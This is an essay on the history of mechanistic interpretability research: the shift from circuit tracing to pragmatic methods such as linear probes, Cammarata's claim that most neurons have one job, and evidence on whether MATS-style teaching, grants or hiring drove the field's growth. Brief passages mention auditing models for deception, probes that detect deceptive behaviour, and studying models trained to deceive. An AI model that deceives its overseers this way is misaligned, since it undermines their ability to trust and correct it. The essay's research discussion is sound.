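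The last reason was that researchers needed better feedback. They had spent years improving the trade-off between how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations and how few features it uses, without knowing whether either number tracked anything they cared about. On a task with an outside measure of success, they would at least find out when they were wrong. I think this is the strongest part of the argument, because a test of this kind exposed the problem.

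### An earlier warning

Critics had questioned whether interpretability was useful well before 2025. In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued on LessWrong that the field was attracting people faster than it was proving useful for safety. He did not expect interpretability to predict what future systems would do, and he thought that using it to audit a model for deception was out of reach. The standard reply, which Nanda had given when he introduced his 200 problems, was that behaviour alone may not expose a deceptive model. Segerie could have accepted that and still doubted that the field's methods would distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one.

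He was largely right about prediction, since even the addition study had given no way to foresee the jump in accuracy. "Out of reach" now looks too strong for deception, because Apollo's probes could detect some deceptive behaviour from a model's activations. But the first major audits for deception relied on models' behaviour rather than their internals, and linear probes were in use before the Distill thread began. Looking inside models had become useful for safety, but the circuit tracing that most newcomers had learned had contributed little to this.

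### Why some researchers kept the ambitious aim

A linear probe finds only what somebody has thought to label. If a model acquired a dangerous tendency nobody had imagined, there would be no examples to train the probe on and no proxy task to reveal the omission. A complete account of the network would have to include the tendency. I think this is the best argument for the ambitious aim, and the DeepMind results do not answer it, because they all concern a danger the researchers had named beforehand.

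A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be used. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. This is a good reason for a field to support some basic research, but it is less helpful for choosing which research to support, since defenders of a dead end could make the same argument.

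*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that interpretability projects will survive only if they raise performance scores, whether or not they explain anything. Interpretability methods take extra work, yet pragmatic researchers judge them on the same scores as methods that ignore a model's internals. The linear probe, for example, detects harmful intent almost perfectly but doesn't show how the model represents that intent or what it does with it.

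Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points to the circuits and orderly patterns researchers have already found in language and image models. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic, but the findings are real. The harder objection to the ambitious aim comes from *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*. It argues that a model might be built entirely from basic variables, as the superposition hypothesis implies, and many of them might still match no concept a person would recognise. A complete catalogue of these variables would then be possible but largely unreadable.

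Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability still coexist. Barez and colleagues treat them as two of six separate orientations, each with its own assumptions and drawbacks.

### What newcomers were now asked to do

In the winter of 2022–23, a newcomer working with Nanda could expect to study the kind of question on his list of open problems. His early trainees worked on such questions, including how networks combine permutations, which Chughtai studied, and how an attention head suppresses copying. A year later, Kissane and Bloom were training sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and Engels then asked whether these autoencoders were worth training.

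The study by Kantamneni and Engels came out months before the announcement, and Nanda's team cited it as one of the reasons to move on, so trainees' papers did not simply follow their mentor's change of direction. This reflects well on the stream, because junior researchers there could publish evidence against a method that their mentor had recommended to beginners the year before. However, the team's results and the trainees' are not wholly independent, since Nanda was involved in both.

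The application itself changed less than the research, since the task grew only from about ten hours in 2023–24 to about 12 in August 2025. The people Nanda chose in that later round began their Berkeley phase in January 2026, a few weeks after the team had published its new priorities. By then the team had named several subjects it wanted to explore:

- the differences between two versions of a model, for example before and after further training;
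- models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive;
- models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

None of these subjects was among the nine categories of 2022, and a one-layer model trained on arithmetic is no use for studying the last two. The pragmatic approach also changes when a project counts as finished. A beginner who traced a circuit in GPT-2 Small was done when the explanation survived its tests, but one with a new method for detecting deception also has to show that it beats a linear probe, and most new methods probably won't. A linear probe takes little compute and is easy to train, so beginners can make the comparison themselves, and ARENA now teaches it.

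### When an agent can do the first project

Agents, programs that write code and run experiments on their own, may change a newcomer's first project more than the pragmatic turn did. Many of the easiest problems on Nanda's list asked people to guess what a neuron detects and then test the guess, which an agent can do for thousands of neurons. Barez and colleagues now treat automated interpretability as its own orientation, and discuss safeguards for it and ways to combine it with human analysis.

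Beginners have little left to do if the goal of the project is to label the neuron. The work is still as valuable as before for learning what a bad explanation looks like, though beginners may find it harder to stay motivated when a machine could finish it in a morning. Someone still has to decide whether to believe the agent, and it is hard to see how people would learn to judge that without having been wrong about a few neurons themselves.

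Nanda's admissions process, which encourages applicants to use language models, already leans this way. When everyone has help with the code, 12 hours of work presumably shows less about how fast applicants can program and more about which results they chose to doubt.

### Cammarata returns to the cat-and-car neuron

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, the second author of *Zoom In* and now a researcher at Goodfire, published a 26,000-word essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He argued that he and the Distill group had misread their best-known evidence. If he is right, the field spent several years trying to untangle networks that were never very tangled, and trained many of its newcomers to do the same.

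His main example is the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. He now says that the shared trait the group failed to find in 2020 is a V shape, which he noticed within seconds of asking himself what one thing the pictures might have in common. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes inhibit it. These are the right kind of tests, because a neuron that merely mixed cats and cars would not be expected to respond to a pool table. The V shape less obviously explains cat legs, which were also on the original list. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape connects them.

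He also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. This bears on the circuit that first led the group to speak of superposition. In that circuit, the model spreads its car feature over neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs. If those neurons detect poses, that would explain why cars and dogs share them.

In the general pattern, which Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, a neuron learns one thing during training and then grows related branches. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Superposition, by contrast, would put unrelated things together. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata as saying that he has stopped thinking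 of neurons as nouns and now asks what each one "lets through and what it keeps out".

The essay also makes a new case for the ambitious aim. Each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword, so understanding the whole network might be easier than understanding one part of it. Cammarata thinks this applies even to something like deception, which probably consists of smaller pieces that a researcher would find only by examining the network. He calls the strongest version of the claim highly speculative.

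### How many neurons have one job?

The most quoted number in the essay comes from a preliminary audit of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Poles appear to be the two directions, positive and negative, in which a neuron's activation can go. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter review of the essay and its reception quotes the full estimate, in which roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

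Readers soon set this beside two figures for GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, and saw a leap in understanding from under 2% to 90%. The three numbers measure different things:

| Model and year | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons, out of all 307,200, that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons, in a random sample of 500, that have one main meaning | About 70% |
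| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles that have one main job, often with offshoots | About 90% |

The 2023 figure and the later one are hard to compare because they use different standards. The 2023 figure reflects what the poor automatic tools of the time could explain, while the later one is a judgement, made with the help of modern AI tools, that a neuron has one main meaning. Better tools and a looser definition would both raise the number, and nobody has published a count that separates the two effects. Sampling error matters little here. A random sample of 500 with a result of 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about two percentage points, so the true share by the same standard is very likely between 66% and 74%.

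The Qwen3-32B figure also differs in that it counts poles rather than neurons. A neuron that responds to legal language in one direction and to cooking in the other has two unrelated meanings, but each pole has only one, so the neuron passes twice. Zvi thought the work important but warned that the 1.7% and 90% figures were not directly comparable.

A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as one job. Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is often a claim about the observer, who has not yet found a good explanation. Sometimes this is plainly true. He found a neuron that responded to "pr" and also to web addresses that looked scrambled but, once decoded, contained "pr" words. But a determined observer can find a label for almost any collection. Hyperdimensional illustrates the essay's idea with an invented neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and explains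 that all of them are made in Italy. Such a label may reflect the ingenuity of the person who thought of it more than what the neuron does, unless it also predicts how the neuron responds to untested inputs.

Nanda raised a similar objection. He found the work interesting, but according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* he called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought that Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic. He also doubted that labels of this kind could ever guarantee a complete picture. Such a label describes what usually activates a neuron, but the network may also use the neuron's weaker responses, or combinations in which a harmless neuron contributes to something harmful.

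Chris Potts, a Stanford professor, considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure need not conflict with Cammarata's, because one could label nine neurons out of ten and still know almost nothing about how millions of them work together to produce an answer.

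The enthusiasm came largely from people outside interpretability. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the essay might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history", while one observer quoted by Zvi noticed that interpretability researchers were calling it fine. Those researchers had reason to wait, because Cammarata himself describes the essay as a working hypothesis, it has not been peer reviewed, and Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February, has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Cammarata has promised a technical companion paper with more detail on larger models, including Kimi K3, where he reports similar results. Other researchers will need the full list of audited neurons and the scoring rules so that they can show the same neurons to people who have not read the essay and see how often they identify the same job for each one.

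## How much of the growth teaching explains

In mid-2020, about ten people worked on circuits projects through the Distill thread's Slack channel. In December 2025, over 600 people attended a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Some of them were academics who had begun calling their existing work mechanistic interpretability, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Teaching is one of several possible reasons for the rest.

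### Six explanations

The Distill thread attracted only three new authors, even though it offered striking results, a model anyone could download, open questions and a public channel. Two years later, Nanda and Redwood added exercises, better software and supervision, and newcomers began to publish. This sequence suggests that teaching contributed to the field's growth. If it was the main cause, growth should follow the courses, and people who took them should stay in the field much more often than similar people who did not.

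The research itself may have attracted people, because a method that seems to work gives hundreds of researchers an obvious next experiment. If so, newcomers should arrive soon after a major paper and mostly use its method, whether or not they have had any training.

Grants and stipends let people do research before anyone would hire them. If money limited the field's growth, the field should have grown when funders had more to spend and slowed when they had less, regardless of how many people wanted to join.

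Hiring gives newcomers a reason to spend months preparing. If hiring was the main cause of the field's growth, that growth should follow job openings at AI companies and start-ups, and newcomers should choose the topics employers want.

Concern about AI risk may have mattered more than anything specific to interpretability. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and many people began to take advanced AI seriously. If this explains the growth, all of AI safety should have jumped in early 2023, and interpretability should have grown no more than other areas.

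The sixth explanation is that experiments were inexpensive to run. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers can study many parts of the subject without huge computing resources. But this cannot explain the timing of the growth. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and academics were running inexpensive experiments on BERT that year. Free models allowed outsiders to take part, but the models had been available for about three years before many outsiders did.

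### What came first

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | The Distill thread begins |
| Late 2021 | SERI MATS starts, and Anthropic publishes its framework for transformers |
| First half of 2022 | Redwood runs its first MLAB course, and Anthropic publishes its study of induction heads |
| November 2022 | Redwood's team publishes the "Mary" and "John" circuit, and OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Nanda begins his list of 200 problems, and Sharkey and two colleagues propose sparse autoencoders |
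| Summer 2023 | Mechanistic interpretability accounts for a fifth of final projects at MATS |
| September–October 2023 | Cunningham's team and then Anthropic publish their sparse autoencoder papers |
| Winter 2023–24 | Mechanistic interpretability accounts for 37% of presentations at MATS |
| July 2024 | The first open workshop receives more than 140 submissions |

Chughtai, Conmy and the other early trainees could study induction heads and the mathematics of attention, because Anthropic had published work on both by the spring of 2022. But they started before anyone had shown that sparse autoencoders worked on a real language model. The 2023 papers that showed this came too late to explain the first wave of newcomers, though Anthropic's earlier papers can help explain it.

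Timing is weak evidence for what caused the growth that followed, because ChatGPT, the GPT-2 Small circuit and Nanda's list all appeared within about two months. Someone who took up interpretability in February 2023 could have been responding to any or all of them.

One funder's records give a rough test of the ChatGPT explanation. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants, many of them to individuals, for work that might reduce risks to humanity's future. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the fund received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The average almost doubled between the first two periods, and ChatGPT appeared only near the end of the second. It rose by another 30% in early 2023.

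These figures cover everything the fund supports, including biosecurity and forecasting, so they don't measure interest in interpretability. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 may also have contributed to the later rise, because it removed a major source of money for such projects and probably sent some applicants to the remaining funders. Still, interest was growing quickly before ChatGPT was released.

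### The rush to sparse autoencoders

The best evidence that results drove the field's growth is the response to Anthropic's October 2023 paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a flurry of follow-up work and cite 11 examples, all from 2024. For two years, the programmes had taught people to trace circuits and patch activations without producing a comparable rush to one method.

But the people who took up the method were often already in the field. Lieberum, an author of one of the 11 works, had noticed the waves in the addition model and led the Chinchilla study. Sharkey, a co-author of another, had helped propose sparse autoencoders. Kissane, the lead author of a third, was a trainee in Nanda's stream. A fourth item is a social-media post by EleutherAI announcing its release of a set of autoencoders. The list is good evidence that a striking result can redirect researchers within months, but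 much weaker evidence that it brings in new ones. To test that, someone would have to check how many of the authors had published nothing on interpretability before October 2023.

The rise in interpretability's share of MATS between the summer and winter programmes also fits this explanation, since the papers came out between the two. But 16 of the 23 winter mentors were new, so the share may have risen because of who was teaching. Nanda's trainees spent five weeks on a remote course before the main programme began on 8 January 2024, so he must have chosen them by early December, when there was still little follow-up work to read.

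Results and teaching are also hard to separate because trainees produced some of the results, including the paper by Cunningham and his co-authors. How much that paper contributed to the rush is disputed. In *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) counted the independent work and Anthropic's together among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft objected that only Anthropic's paper had given others enough evidence to build on. If the objection is right, the rush would have happened without the trainees. Zhang, the main author of the recommendations, found the objection plausible but did not feel qualified to judge it.

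### Who paid for the newcomers

The Long-Term Future Fund publishes the amount and date of most of its grants, and several went to people and projects mentioned earlier in this history.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | SERI MATS | $316,000 | An eight-week mentoring programme |
| August 2023 | Bryce Meyer | $50,000 | Free interpretability software |
| August 2023 | Nathaniel Monson | $70,000 | Six months of study, with the aim of solving one of Nanda's 200 problems |
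| October 2023 | Logan Riggs, listed as Logan Smith | $40,000 | Research on sparse autoencoders |
| October 2023 | Hoagy Cunningham | $35,923 | The sparse autoencoder paper and later research |
| December 2023 | Brian Tan | $61,460 | A pilot course on mechanistic interpretability in Manila |
| March 2024 | Apart Research | $272,800 | Hackathons and fellowships in AI safety |

The fund paid for a good deal of the teaching as well as for research, so teaching and money are only partly separate explanations. ARM Fund's *Grants* page, which covers earlier awards recommended by the same team, also lists $195,000 to help Jessica Rumbelow start an interpretability organisation, Leap Laboratories. Rumbelow was a MATS mentor by the winter of 2023–24, so the grant may have helped to produce a teacher as well as an employer.

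The direct effect of the stipends was small. The fund's public list for May 2023 to April 2024 has 13 grants whose descriptions mention mechanistic interpretability, worth about $544,000 in total. At the rate Riggs received, $40,000 every six months, that would have supported about seven people for a year. The real total is higher, because some recipients asked the fund not to report their grants and the descriptions of the sparse autoencoder grants don't use the term. But even several times this amount would not have supported hundreds of researchers.

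The fund mattered more because a few of the people it supported built things that many others used. It had been paying Riggs for about two years when Zhang and colleagues wrote their report, so some of his stipends came before the sparse autoencoder paper. Cunningham's only listed grant dates from the month after the paper appeared. Meyer's grant went toward the kind of software beginners depended on.

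Universities received larger sums. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, gave Northeastern University $562,128 over two years for David Bau's research on interpreting large language models. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) gives that date and records a later grant of $116,072 for a postdoctoral researcher in Bau's lab. Its *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024) records the next award, $1,095,017 over two years, which was almost twice the size of the first.

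Open Philanthropy also gave Harvard $1 million for work led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. Longterm Wiki's *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* dates the grant to January 2024. These four grants total about $2.8 million. They supported growth within universities, which a count of MATS or ARENA trainees would miss.

The field appears to have kept growing after grants became harder to get, which suggests that grants did not control its pace. At the end of 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for all applicants. Bergal and colleagues report that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the fund's grants from earlier that year. The fund raised it several more times, up to about September 2023. In 2023, Nanda's stream and ARENA's courses expanded, and trainees published some of their best-known papers. This is only modest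 evidence against money as the main cause, because interpretability projects may have been good enough to meet the higher standard.

Money limited how many people MATS could train. In the winter of 2023–24, it could not fund everyone its mentors wanted, so it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which made room for about 18 more participants in a cohort of 63. Few participants seem to have needed the higher rate, and 30% of the former participants MATS surveyed would have come without a stipend. This suggests that donors' money helped more by funding places than by attracting people to fill them, although the survey could not include anyone whom a low stipend had kept away.

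### Were the labs hiring?

Anthropic made interpretability a central part of its work when it was founded in 2021, but its demand for researchers is easier to document in later years. Zhang and colleagues believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers their fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders. The fund then raised its standard for mechanistic interpretability specifically, because recent advances had made other money and jobs easier to find. In the fund's account, research results came first, and jobs and outside money followed.

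By 2025, Amodei was publicly recruiting for interpretability. He wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability", hiring scientists and engineers, and investing in interpretability start-ups. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the subject and called for many more independent and academic researchers to work on it. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

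Amodei's essay shows that at least one large employer wanted more people than it could find, or wanted a larger pool to choose from. But it gives no number of vacancies, and Amodei had reason to make interpretability sound attractive because Anthropic, which he runs, hoped to gain a commercial advantage from it. He also called it an ideal time to join the field because recent results on circuits had opened up so many directions, so some of the demand resulted from the research itself. The essay came more than three years after SERI MATS began, so it can help explain why the field kept growing but not why it started to grow.

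Hiring also affects how much teaching could achieve. If labs have ten jobs and fifty qualified applicants, training ten more people changes who gets the jobs and perhaps raises the standard, but doesn't add jobs. If labs can fill only six of the ten jobs, the same training could add four researchers to the field. Amodei's appeal suggests that labs had more jobs than they could fill in 2025. The evidence from early 2024 is more mixed. Over the winter programme, MATS participants came to see a lack of mentors and collaborators as much less of an obstacle, but a lack of funding as more of one. Still, of the 42 who asked the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for an extension of their projects, 30 succeeded.

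### What the mix of subjects at MATS can show

MATS gave participants in every subject much the same office, stipend and support, yet interpretability had the largest share of participants. This looks at first like a natural experiment. If the teaching was the same, something about interpretability itself must have attracted people.

This is weak evidence because MATS limited what applicants could choose. It first selected mentors based on how useful their research might be, what trusted experts thought of it and how supporting them would affect the field. It could not afford every participant the mentors asked for, so its executives decided how many places each mentor would get. The total number of places depended on donations, which depended partly on how much donors liked the mentors. Mechanistic interpretability's share of that winter's presentations was almost the same as its share of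 the mentors, and probably would have been whatever the applicants preferred.

Applicants' first choices, recorded before they knew how many places each subject had, would be a better measure of preference. MATS staff reported strong interest in interpretability among applicants, so preference must have played some part, but the staff published no breakdown by subject.

Applications to MATS rose about fivefold between the winter of 2023–24 and the summer of 2026, while the program was adding other subjects and trying to reduce interpretability's share. The growth in demand for AI safety training evidently didn't depend on interpretability. This fits the idea that concern about AI brought people into the field and the choice of mentors then influenced which subject they learned.

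### Selection or training?

Even if most successful newcomers went through a programme, the programme may have picked people who would have succeeded anyway. MATS did pick able people. In the winter of 2023–24, 40% of those it admitted had a perfect score on a general programming test, compared with 15% of applicants.

MATS also asked participants at the start of that programme what they would most likely have done without it. The four most common answers were:

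- independent alignment research without a mentor (24%);
- a job at a technology company outside alignment (21%);
- independent alignment research with a mentor (13%);
- taking classes (13%).

At most 37% expected that they would have done alignment research without MATS, and about two thirds of those would have had no mentor. MATS may have improved or sped up their work, but it didn't create their interest. The 21% who would have had ordinary technology jobs are the most likely to have entered the field because of MATS. However, these answers are guesses about a single winter and cover every subject MATS taught. They also assume that only MATS was missing, not every similar programme. One participant would have gone to the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme nearby, and would have returned to a PhD only if Astra hadn't existed either.

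Participants' average rating of their own technical skill rose by about 1.5 points out of 10 over the ten-week programme. Nobody surveyed similar people who had spent those ten weeks working alone, and they would presumably have improved too.

The survey of earlier participants, in which 78% thought their publication possibly or probably depended on MATS, has the same weakness. "Possibly" is vague, and people are poor judges of what they would have done without the program. Some of their other answers suggest a smaller effect. According to MATS, 10% said the program brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said it did so by one to six months, and 8% said it made the work much better.

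Publication records allow a more objective test, if someone can separate the two effects:

effect of training = share who published − share of the same people who would have published anyway

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of the unsigned analysis of its admissions, counts 26 people with at least one publication among the 42 in the summer 2024 cohort (labelled 6.0), or 62%. The share who would have published without MATS can't be observed. If it was 30%, training added 32 percentage points, but if it was 60%, training added only two.

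Comparing people who received more and less training does not separate the effect of training from the effect of selection. In cohort 6.1, which appears to consist of people who stayed on for the extension, 31 of 33 people (94%) published. The three other pairs of cohorts show the same pattern with smaller gaps. A few extra months of support could well help people finish a paper. But for the winter 2023–24 extension, MATS kept the people who already looked most likely to publish, considering their mentors' recommendations, the grades on their research plans and whether they had won outside funding.

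The same analysis tested how well applications predict publication. Its predictions had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.78 for the four cohorts it examined, which means they ranked a person who later published above one who did not about three times out of four. In the two most recent of the four, the strongest predictor was the applicant's previous publication record.

This supports the idea that selection matters, though the figures are probably too high because the analysis tested its predictions on the same people it used to make them. The samples were also tiny. For one cohort of 21 people, the AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.97.

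Training could be useful even if experience accurately predicted who would publish. If training raised the chance of publishing from 60% to 80% for experienced applicants and from 20% to 40% for inexperienced ones, experience would predict publication well, even though training added 20 percentage points for both groups.

### A fair comparison

Researchers should compare MATS participants with applicants who only just missed a place. MATS describes those it narrowly rejects as generally quite talented. In 2026 each stream ranked its applicants, so it should be possible to identify from the records the last person admitted to each stream and the first one turned away. A researcher could then follow both for two years.

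Suppose half of the applicants who missed admission would publish and 70% of those admitted did. At the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS now has about 100 mentors per cohort, some of whom share a stream, so two or three cohorts might be enough. A study of interpretability alone would need more cohorts.

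Some people in the rejected group also received help. Jay Bailey missed the in-person phase of Nanda's stream, but in June 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund paid $50,000 for him to spend six months on Joseph Bloom's decision-transformer project. He would count as untrained in a comparison, although he had taken Nanda's remote course and then worked with an experienced collaborator. The comparison would therefore measure the benefit of MATS over the next best option, which is smaller than the benefit of all the teaching together.

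The comparison would also leave out the effect of people who created opportunities for others. One survey respondent told MATS that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". If that is right, the programme deserves some credit for Apollo's later interpretability research and its list of open problems, even if MATS did not train the people who did the work. One former participant's opinion is weak evidence, but a few such cases could matter more than the average effect on trainees.

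### Which causes were necessary?

This kind of growth required models that outsiders could run, since few beginners could have studied a company's private models. It also required early results, because the exercises, the software and most of the first problems drew on what Anthropic and Redwood had already found. The Distill thread suggests that neither was enough, but the comparison is imperfect because the thread was about InceptionV1, which interested far fewer people than language models did.

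The mentoring programmes also needed money from people who were already worried about AI risk before ChatGPT. Probably no one else would have paid for SERI MATS in 2022. Interpretability as a whole did not depend on that money. Academics had built a popular workshop and won a conference track without it by 2020, and they would surely have continued to study language models.

ChatGPT, the sparse autoencoder papers and hiring by labs came too late to start the growth but probably sped it up. The autoencoder papers clearly changed what researchers worked on. Hiring by labs let more researchers stay in the field after their grants ran out, and by 2024 it had become important enough for one funder to step back.

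Teaching probably sped up the field's growth, and it was among the earliest causes to do so. Without it, capable people would still have found the field through labs and universities, but more slowly, and fewer would have come from outside machine learning. Its effect was probably greatest in 2022 and 2023, when there were few jobs and beginners had almost nowhere else to get advice.

Conmy's early career shows why nobody can put a percentage on teaching's contribution. Between the GPT-2 Small study and his job at Google DeepMind, he received $52,000 to spend six months with Nanda, according to ARM Fund. A free model, an early result, a grant, a mentor and an employer each played a part, and losing any one of them might have ended his work in the field or only delayed it. The order of events in 2022 and 2023 is well documented, so we can be fairly confident that several causes were needed.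 Any estimate of teaching's share would be a guess until someone tracks what happened to the applicants who were turned away.
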